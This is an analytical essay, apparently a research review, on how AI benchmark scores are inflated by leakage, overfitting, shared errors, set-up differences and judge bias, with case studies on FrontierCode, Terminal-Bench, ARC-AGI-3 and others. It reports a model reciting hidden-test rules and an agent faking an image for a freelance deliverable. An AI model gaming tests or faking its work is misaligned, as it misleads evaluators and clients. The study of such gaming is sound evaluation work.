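Each fall is also partly due to the remaining tasks being harder. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of the tasks that remained for Doubao-Seed. If it had solved tasks of each length at its original rate, it would have scored about 76% on the clean tasks, so the harder mix accounts for more than half of its 4-point loss. The same adjustment explains only about a quarter of GPT-4's loss, so the downward trend remains after adjusting for difficulty.

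### Whether leakage is getting worse

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a sharp worsening within a month, while Wu and colleagues found that contamination mattered less and less. Both can be right, because leakage can increase while its effect on scores shrinks. Memory raises a score only on questions that the model would otherwise have failed. As models improve, they fail fewer questions on any given benchmark, so a newer model can have trained on more of the answers and still gain less from them. ERNIE's results follow this pattern, with a large apparent gain on hard science questions and a small one on easy ones. So do the SWE-bench results, where filtering had the most effect on the longer tasks.

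The two studies also cover different periods and different kinds of leakage. The newest model in the BenchChecker timeline is GPT-5, from August 2025, and that study looks for fixes that a model could have learned simply from training on public code. The evidence that leakage is getting worse comes from late 2026 and concerns whole test sets and the rules of hidden graders. The first kind of leakage could therefore decline while the second increases.

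There is still little evidence of acceleration. The Kimi comparison shows an increase from one version to the next, but only for one developer. The continuation test found severe leakage in at least one recent model, but two of the four base models it covered had few leaked questions. Because it covered only a single point in time, it doesn't show whether such leakage used to be rarer. Running the same test on earlier base models from the same four companies would show whether leakage has increased.

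## Disagreement that has other causes than gaming

A model's scores on two benchmarks can disagree without any gaming. One test may be harder, the model may be better at one skill than another, different people may have run the tests differently, or the answer key may be wrong. Evaluators rarely catch a model reciting a hidden test, and the evidence they usually have is two scores that disagree.

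### A harder test or an overfitted model

In October 2026 Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, published eight models' scores on two versions of FrontierCode, its benchmark of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop (points) | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 1.4 |
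| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 3.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 3.3 |

Overfitting would produce this pattern if Anthropic and OpenAI had prepared less for version 1.1 than the other developers. The other six models' scores would then have been inflated on the old version but not on the new one. This is plausible because Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models, and Ihle's study found that such models do relatively well on public benchmarks.

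A harder test that separates models better would produce the same pattern. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, and code that fails any one of these scores zero. Suppose a task goes from seven blocking criteria to ten, and a model meets each one independently. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion passes all of them 70% of the time before the change and 60% after. With a 90% chance, the pass rate falls from 48% to 35%, so the weaker model loses more.

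The rankings favour this second explanation. Apart from SWE-2, the only models to change places were Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had been 0.3 points apart. Overfitting could explain all the drops only if weaker models were more overfitted, almost without exception. That is possible, but a steeper test would explain the drops without this coincidence.

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Judging by Muse Wonder 1.0, its new score is about what a model with 47% on the old version would get, so SWE-2's old score was only 3 points higher than expected. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, each score is an average of five runs on 100 tasks. Luck in the runs could typically move such a score by up to 2 points, so an excess of 3 points wouldn't be very surprising. Cognition could also have trained SWE-2 on tasks built in the same way as its benchmark,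 which would raise the score without leaking any benchmark items.

Cognition may already have data that would help decide between overfitting and difficulty. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes Diamond, a subset of the original version containing the 50 hardest tasks. Overfitting to the old version should help on its hard tasks at least as much as on its easy ones. So if Grok 4.7 was already much further behind Opus 5.5 on the hardest old tasks, difficulty would be the better explanation for its later drop. Writing new tasks to the old standard would be a more direct test, because models that had overfitted to version 1.1 would lose points on these too, even though they were no harder.

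### Strengths that come from specialised training

Models also have uneven scores because their developers train them for different work. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7% on both SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and OTIS-AIME 2025, a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. That score placed it first of seven models in coding but second to last in mathematics. GPT-5 scored 63.0% in coding and 91.9% in mathematics. An evaluator who predicted coding scores from mathematics scores would find Opus 4's coding score suspiciously high.

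OpenAI found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised details of SWE-bench Verified, so leakage is a concern with that benchmark. But leakage from one benchmark cannot explain "Claudiness", the pattern in which Claude models do relatively well on many agentic tests. Specialised training in a skill should raise scores on most tests of it, including private ones, while preparation for a single benchmark should mainly raise the score on that benchmark.

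Two tests in the same category may require different skills. NIST tested models on two hacking benchmarks. Opus 4 and GPT-5 were nearly equal on CVE-Bench (66.7% and 65.6%), but GPT-5 led on Cybench by 73.5% to 46.9%. If one benchmark had been private and the other public, an evaluator could easily have mistaken the disagreement between them for evidence of gaming.

Comparing a specialised model with the model it came from avoids some of these problems. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning on coding. These are the two models' scores, including the later ones on FrontierCode 2.0:

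| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

SWE-2's gain is about the same on every test, including three that Cognition did not make and one that it published almost seven weeks after the model. If Cognition had only fitted SWE-2 to FrontierCode 1.1, the gain should have been concentrated there, so most of it looks like real skill at coding.

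SWE-2 gained 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. Version 2.0 separates models more strongly, so if the first gain was entirely real, the second should have been larger. Muse Wonder 1.0, for example, beat Kimi K3 by 2.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.6 on version 2.0. By this comparison, about half of SWE-2's gain on version 1.1 carried over, and the other half was luck or specific to that version.

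### Abilities that developers remove

A developer can also deliberately lower one of its model's scores. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%, so removing the material moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of it to behind it.

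Moonshot's comparison of the two versions points to the cuts as the reason for the released K3.1 Pro's hacking score, a much simpler explanation than inflated coding scores. An outsider who didn't know about the cuts might suspect inflation because K3.1 Pro beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 8 points on the original tasks in the MaxxBench replication, and a better programmer should usually be better at exploiting software too. The released version still scored far above the older Kimi K3's 33.3%, so most of K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking did not depend on the removed material.

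Normally only the developer can make such a comparison, and Moonshot has an interest in appearing careful. Outsiders can check whether the weakness appears on several tests of the subject whose data was removed and nowhere else. If K3.1 Pro also did badly on private coding tests unrelated to security, missing hacking data would not explain those scores.

Refusals need a separate check, because a model that declines a task gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. The evaluator can usually tell a refusal from a failed attempt by reading the output. Refusals affect coding tests too. Terminal-Bench reports that the errors remaining in version 4.0 are largely refusals and outputs that exceed the length limit.

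### Differences in how people run a test

Different companies sometimes publish very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that AI companies published with their new models in September. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%, respectively. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but anyone who took its score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would think Sol was about 20 points ahead.

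Marie suggests that differences this large come from the benchmark version, the scoring, the limits on time and tokens, or the agent software, which is the program around the model that gives it tools and controls what it sees and when it has to stop. SWE-agent, for example, raised GPT-4 Turbo's performance by 10.7 points without changing the model. Computing resources can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least resources.

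Agreement between two tables can also be misleading. Anthropic and Google both listed a score of 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, but Google had copied the figure from Anthropic. Meta's table listed 68.3%.

Scores also change when the same agent repeats a benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and two kinds of agent software. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

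Technical failures can lower a benchmark score, and the score alone doesn't show whether they occurred. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems had connection errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. Epoch AI generally counted such problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved only one problem, so the errors probably made little difference to its score. The same errors would have lowered the score of a model that could solve half the problems by about 8 percentage points.

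The same page has some evidence on whether outside hosting companies lower open models' scores on private tests. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on public benchmarks through both its developer and an outside host, Fireworks, and the model performed equally well through both. Connection errors were very common at Fireworks, so for FrontierMath, Epoch AI randomly sampled 100 problems and retried each one until it went through. Hosting is therefore unlikely to explain a low private score, at least for this model.

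Epoch AI checked whether developers, who choose their own settings, publish scores that others can reproduce. It compared its own results on GPQA Diamond with the published scores of eight models from 2023 to 2025, one per company, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. The largest differences were for Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, and Mistral Large, whose published score was 2.7 points lower.

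With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, the check could have missed an exaggeration of 4 to 6 points in any single model, but it is more informative about the group. The published scores were on average 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1 point, so these companies probably did not exaggerate by more than 2 or 3 points in general. The 10-point difference for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have been unusual.

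But this check cannot detect leakage. Running both models in the same way removes only the effect of the settings. Epoch AI and the companies used the same questions, so a model that had memorised some of the answers would have scored too high in both sets of tests.

However, using the same agent software for every model is not always fair. Cognition runs some models in their developers' own programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, which those models may have been trained to use. A model that does worse in a different program may only have had less training with it.

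### Errors in the test itself

Faulty questions can make a good model look much weaker on one benchmark than on another. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page for June 12, 2026 lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350. With 43% of the main problems faulty, a model that could solve 90% of the sound ones but got no credit for the rest would have scored about 51%. If the same model had scored 90% on another mathematics test, an evaluator might have suspected that the other test's questions had leaked.

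Mantell and Stewart report that all scores rose after the correction and the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main tiers and 88% on Tier 4. The errors had apparently lowered all the models' scores in much the same way, so the old version was still useful for comparing models, though not for judging how much mathematics they could do.

Other errors affect some models more than others. In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one of the 48 Tier 4 problems. The models that had solved it were GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings, all from OpenAI, so the error had lowered only OpenAI's scores, by about 2 points each.

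Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of a public FrontierMath problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer did not match the official one. When models from different companies give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may well be incorrect.

A wrong answer key can also help detect gaming. A model that works out its own answers should rarely reach a wrong official answer, unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. A model that matches many wrong answers has therefore probably seen the key. The uncorrected FrontierMath problems could be used to test OpenAI's models this way, since OpenAI had most of the solutions.

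### Scores near the top or bottom of the scale

Equal differences in ability do not produce equal differences in score. The table below uses the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 0.1 per point. The easy test has a difficulty of 130 and the hard one 160.

| Capability of the model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
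| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% |

Each model is 10 points more capable than the one above it. The two strongest are 7 points apart on the easy test but 23 on the hard one. Someone who looked only at the scores might think the third model was trained for the easy test, because it scored close to the best model there but far below it on the hard test.

Measurement errors also matter more near the ends of the scale. An error of 3 percentage points shifts the estimate of a model's capability by about 1 point at a score of 50%, but by about 6 points at 95%. A nearly perfect score is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a model will do on another test.

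Terminal-Bench shows both effects. In Cognition's comparison, six recent models scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1 but between 20% and 58% on version 4. SWE-2 came first on version 2.1 with 92.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. On version 4, it scored 27.3%, less than half of Astra's 57.9%.

The ceiling explains why Astra's large advantage did not show up on the older test, but not why SWE-2 scored higher on it, since a less capable model never has the higher expected score on the curve. However, SWE-2 led by less than 3 points, and computing resources made a bigger difference than that on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The two versions may also test somewhat different skills, and some developers may have prepared for the older one.

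Gaming can be hard to see when scores are close to zero. If a model scores 8% on a familiar test and 3% on a new one, the drop is only 5 points, but more than half of its original score was specific to the first test.

### Checks to make before calling a gap gaming

Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a useful case for trying these checks in order. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, lists a score of 65.7%, and Cognition's table lists 21.5% for the previous model, Kimi K3, so there is a gain of 44 points to explain.

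1. Check that the gap is too large to be luck, and allow for the number of other gaps the evaluator looked at. A gain of 44 points is far outside the 2.2 to 6.0 points by which single runs of an agent varied on SWE-bench Verified.

2. Check that both scores come from the same version of the benchmark and a similar set-up. A third model that appears in both sources can help. GPT-6 Astra has 57.9% in Cognition's table and 58.2% in Moonshot's, so the two are probably comparable, although Moonshot may have taken more care over the settings for its own model.

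3. Read the failed attempts, and set aside faulty tasks, refusals and technical errors. If K3 often ran out of tokens, for example, a newer model could gain many points just by finishing in time.

4. Convert the scores to odds, and give little weight to tests near the floor or ceiling. K3.1 Pro's odds of success are 7 times K3's, and neither score is close to 0% or 100%.

5. Find out what the developer trained the model for and what it removed, then look at other tests of the same skill. Moonshot's broad further training could well have improved command-line work. But on the company's own benchmark of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, an increase in the odds of about 1.2 times. The two tests may need different skills, so a private test of command-line work would be a better comparison.

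6. Compare the model with others that had similar scores on the familiar test, using a fresh copy or altered tasks. In the MaxxBench replication, K3.1 Pro's drop was not clearly larger than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, but nobody can assume that this carries over to Terminal-Bench.

7. Look for direct evidence in the model's output. K3.1 Pro stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 9 of 63 tasks. If it solved all nine only because it knew those rules, they would account for about 14 points of the gain. The true figure could be higher, since it may have used rules that it did not state, or lower, since it might have solved some of the nine anyway. Gaming, deliberate or not, probably explains part of the 44 points, but most of the gain could still be real.

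## Agreement that does not show ability

Evaluators usually check for gaming by looking for a score that is out of line with the model's other scores. A model can pass all of these checks and still be overrated, because leakage, practice or shared errors can raise its scores on many tests at once.

Leakage produces agreement that does not show ability when it reaches many public benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on each of 20 benchmarks, and its training data contained the answers to a quarter of each. It gets that quarter right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 70% on every benchmark, the same as a model that can solve 70% without leaked answers. Real leaks are less even. ERNIE-5.5-Flash had a high average over 20 benchmarks, but it reproduced 96% of one and none of another.

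A private benchmark can expose this kind of inflation, but not practice with a whole class of tasks to which it belongs.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmark makers like tasks that a computer can grade, because human graders are slow and expensive. Developers who use reinforcement learning like such tasks for the same reason, since they have to reward a huge number of attempts. So a model may get a lot of practice on the kinds of task that benchmarks use and much less on work that no program can grade. Its scores will then agree with one another and overstate how well it does on other work.

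*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from coding. The announcement of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder reported results on eight coding-related tasks, but five of them were issue resolution much like SWE-bench, so the results were far from independent. The software company JetBrains describes the paper in *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026) as its position paper for a workshop held alongside the machine-learning conference ICML.

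To test how well SWE-bench training transfers to other tasks, Shibaev and colleagues wrote new tasks using Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write a method (a named piece of a program) from its description, finish a half-written one, or use an error report to find and repair a corrupted one. The researchers graded answers to 359 test items with Django's own tests. They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

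They tested seven models that other groups had trained on SWE-bench-style trajectories, which are records of an agent working through an issue step by step. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model it started from:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
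| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 other results got worse. Four of the seven models did worse on most of the new tests (the paper's text gives the number as five). Six of the seven did worse on repair, the task most like SWE-bench.

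Six of the seven improved at writing methods, so there may have been a little transfer. But none of these gains reached 5 points, and the standard error of each could be as high as 3.5. Four of the models also share a starting model, so if that model scored low by chance, all four would appear to have improved.

The larger problem is that the new tests changed the format as well as the task. On SWE-bench these models work as agents with tools, but here they had to answer in a single reply. Two of them, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which probably explains much of the largest drops in score. Practice with a format can make a large difference. When the researchers trained a small model on the repair task, its repair score rose from 17.8% to 41.0%, while its LiveCodeBench score barely changed. Zhang and colleagues gave models the same practice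 before testing them on other benchmarks. Doing that here would show whether the seven models had lost any skill or were just unused to answering this way.

The researchers trained two models separately on each of the three tasks. Scores on the trained task rose in all six cases, by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of the 18 results on other tests got worse. The models were fairly small and the training was narrow. Cognition's SWE-2 gained about 5 points on each of five coding benchmarks, so training on coding can carry over, at least to other tests of coding agents.

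Shibaev and colleagues did not check whether the seven models had also improved on other issue-resolution benchmarks. If the models had improved, a developer could have reported consistent gains on several benchmarks even though the models had got no better at repairing a method in the same codebase.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Many models share a base model or were trained on another model's output (distillation). They can inherit that model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

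*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

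The most extreme case was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,000, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A study that includes both in effect counts one model twice, so a correlation between benchmarks across 71 models may rest on far fewer than 71 independent cases.

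Good models also agree when the official answer is wrong, so a shared error doesn't always reflect a shared weakness. This could partly explain why more accurate models agree more, since faulty questions make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong as models improve. Some questions also have one wrong option that is much more plausible than the others, which can lead models to the same error.

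When one model grades another, shared errors can inflate the score. Suppose a judge uses its own answers as the key, and 80% of them are correct. A weaker model gets 60% of the questions right, all of them questions the judge also gets right. On the 20% where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the judge wrongly adds 12 points and gives the weaker model 72%. Kim and colleagues found that each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

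A judge can rank models well and still overrate them badly. The Remote Labor Index counts how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional, in the opinion of human evaluators. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace those evaluators with an AI agent. The developers of the index adjusted this judge until it matched the human pass rate for four older models, 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer ones:

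| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but the judge gave the new models more than twice the score they deserved. The Center for AI Safety explains that judging this work requires the skill with professional software that the agents lack. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. To catch that, a judge has to open the file and see how crude the actual 3D model is.

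### Benchmarks chosen for agreeing with other benchmarks

Benchmarks can also agree because of how people choose them. If researchers trust a new benchmark because it ranks models like the old ones do, that agreement is not independent evidence that the old rankings were right.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each benchmark partly on how closely its ranking of models agrees with those of other benchmarks in the same field. It measures this by averaging Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, and calls an average above 0.7 high consistency and one below 0.4 low. This is a reasonable way to notice a broken test, since a mathematics benchmark that ranks models differently from all the others may well have faulty questions, but it may also be the only one that developers have not prepared their models for.

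In the earlier model of shared preparation, two ordinary benchmarks correlate at 0.60. A new benchmark with the same amount of noise but unaffected by shared preparation would correlate with an ordinary one at only 1/√(2 × 2.5), or about 0.45. Anyone who kept only benchmarks that correlate above 0.5 would reject it, even though ability accounts for 50% of its variance and only 40% of an ordinary benchmark's. In real data, NQ-Open agreed poorly with other benchmarks until Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same training, so such a filter might have removed it just because developers had prepared unequally.

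In practice, agreement has little influence on Qian and colleagues' overall score. They combine three measures:

quality = 0.3 × (consistency + 1)/2 + 0.3 × discriminability + 0.4 × alignment

Discriminability is high when models' scores are spread out. Alignment is high when larger models in a family rarely fail questions that smaller ones solve. Consistency ranged from 0.52 to 0.79 across the 15 benchmarks, a difference that can change the total score by only 0.04. The mathematics benchmark AIME 2024 had the lowest consistency but the highest total score, 0.79.

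Qian and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity. They reply that they average over many widely used benchmarks and that their other two measures, discriminability and alignment, don't refer to other benchmarks. Averaging does not help if the benchmarks all reward the same preparation, but the second reply is stronger. They use only those two measures to choose the best questions for a shorter test. Adding consistency lowered the shorter test's agreement with the full rankings from a tau of 0.93 to 0.65.

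Alignment is circular in its own way, though, because it favours questions on which larger models do better. A question that a small model solves and a larger one fails may be faulty, or it may test something that size does not improve. After the selection, the gap between the 72-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct grew from 12 points to 27. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the researchers had used these models to choose the questions. But the gap between two base models they had not used, with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, also grew, from 17 points to 28. So most of the effect seems to extend to other models, at least closely related ones.

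### Right once or right every time

An accurate high score can also mislead a reader who takes it for reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, tested this with questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right in four runs each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

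The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when every answer had to be right. The stricter standard also widened small differences between models, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29 points behind.

If a model made errors independently on 3% of tries, it would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors fell mostly on a few questions, as in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try and only 97.9% when allowed four. Someone who runs the same task every day would therefore find the model very dependable on most tasks and useless on a few, and the 97.8% average does not show this difference.

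The models also tended to fail the same questions, as in Kim and colleagues' older data. When at least three models made errors in a family of questions, the question failed most often accounted for 61% of the failures, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on random questions. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

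These results probably make models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel had failed it, and kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Even after that selection, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on a single try. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 in a row right. Kelly and colleagues have shown that a near-perfect average can hide repeated failures on simple tasks, but not that the best models are less consistent than people.

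### Unusual tasks that models soon learned

Models improved very quickly on two prominent tests of unfamiliar tasks, where they should have stayed weak if preparation for familiar tests explained most high scores.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its small grid worlds, while leading AI models scored under 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

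All of these scores come from the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also ran the OpenAI models in an adapted set-up that preserves their hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. In that set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up, compared with 35.2% in the standard one. So a model may do badly in the standard set-up because it loses what it has learned, even if it can work out the rules.

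These scores are unlikely to come from memorised answers, since the scored environments are not public. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the rules and objects in a game. In the adapted set-up, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

Progress on the Remote Labor Index has been almost as fast, and its 240 projects, which include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, are much closer to real work. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by the middle of 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its launch, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra.

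The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% combines better models with better equipment. By mid-2026 each agent had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough. The combination matters little to a client, who can use the same equipment, but it makes the models' own improvement harder to measure.

Both tests were also public targets by then. ARC Prize had published some of the ARC-AGI-3 environments and awarded a $37,500 milestone prize for open-source entries submitted by June 30 (ARC Prize, 2026). Anthropic included the Remote Labor Index in its launch results, so it had a reason to want a high score. A developer could make practice games like those in ARC-AGI-3 or commission projects like those in the index.

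Such practice would affect the two tests differently. A model that trained on thousands of freelance projects and now satisfies clients is still good at freelance work. Playing grid games has little use in itself, so a score on ARC-AGI-3 is interesting mainly as evidence that a model can handle something new, and that evidence is weaker if the model has practised many similar games. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a step-function change in capability but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

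### Tests that developers have less reason to prepare for

Another approach is to choose tasks so useless that nobody would train on them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five esoteric programming languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and programs in Whitespace consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Python has at least 340 times as many public projects on GitHub as any of the five.

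The March 2026 benchmark uses the same 80 problems in every language. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could see the results of running its code and try again. The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set in these languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

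Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop mainly to unfamiliarity, but these languages would also be hard for an excellent Python programmer. Testing people who had just read the manual would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the difficulty of the languages themselves.

Tools made some difference. The EsoLang-Bench website reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck when it could run the interpreter itself. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026) described a more effective strategy, in which the strongest agents wrote a program in a familiar language to generate the esoteric code. Their results in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 depended on being able to do this. The agents were working around the unfamiliar language more than mastering it, but a good human programmer might do the same, and turning an unfamiliar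 problem into a familiar one is arguably a general ability.

These figures describe models from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 trailed GPT-6 Astra by two generations of progress on ARC-AGI-3, so current models may no longer fail. Developers may also start training for the benchmark. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 set even though grid puzzles have no commercial value, which weakens Sharma and Chopra's argument that training on languages without commercial value makes no economic sense. An interpreter can automatically grade programs in esoteric languages, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. Evaluators could stay ahead of such training by inventing a new language after each model's release.

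A model can lead on varied paid work and still fail almost completely at visual tasks that people find easy. Claude Fable 5 had the best score on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Fable 5 solved 3.5% and GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

The best evidence on whether recent gains extend beyond published targets may come from Humanity's First Exam. Google's researchers wrote its questions between May and July 2026 and published the benchmark in November, so other developers had no published test to aim at in the meantime. The paper includes earlier and later versions of several models, none of which belonged to the panel that selected the questions:

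| Earlier and later version | Single tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 85.7% → 93.4% | 49.7% → 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 96.8% → 97.8% | 83.4% → 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.1% → 97.3% | 79.1% → 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 83.8% → 87.1% | 44.7% → 56.8% |

All four later versions did better on both measures. Fewer refusals explain only about 2 points of Fable's 24-point gain on the stricter measure. The test was not completely isolated from developers, because its categories came from AI mistakes that people shared widely on social media, and the researchers tried out questions on commercial models while writing them. But training aimed at this benchmark is unlikely to explain the gains by Anthropic and OpenAI.

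The gains still fit both the deep and the contingent readings of the general factor, because developers may have worked on visual perception separately. The models' ranking also changes from test to test. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but it got all 16 answers right less often (73.7% against 83.4%). A single ability behind every result would not produce that reversal by itself, but differences in set-up or in what the tests require could.
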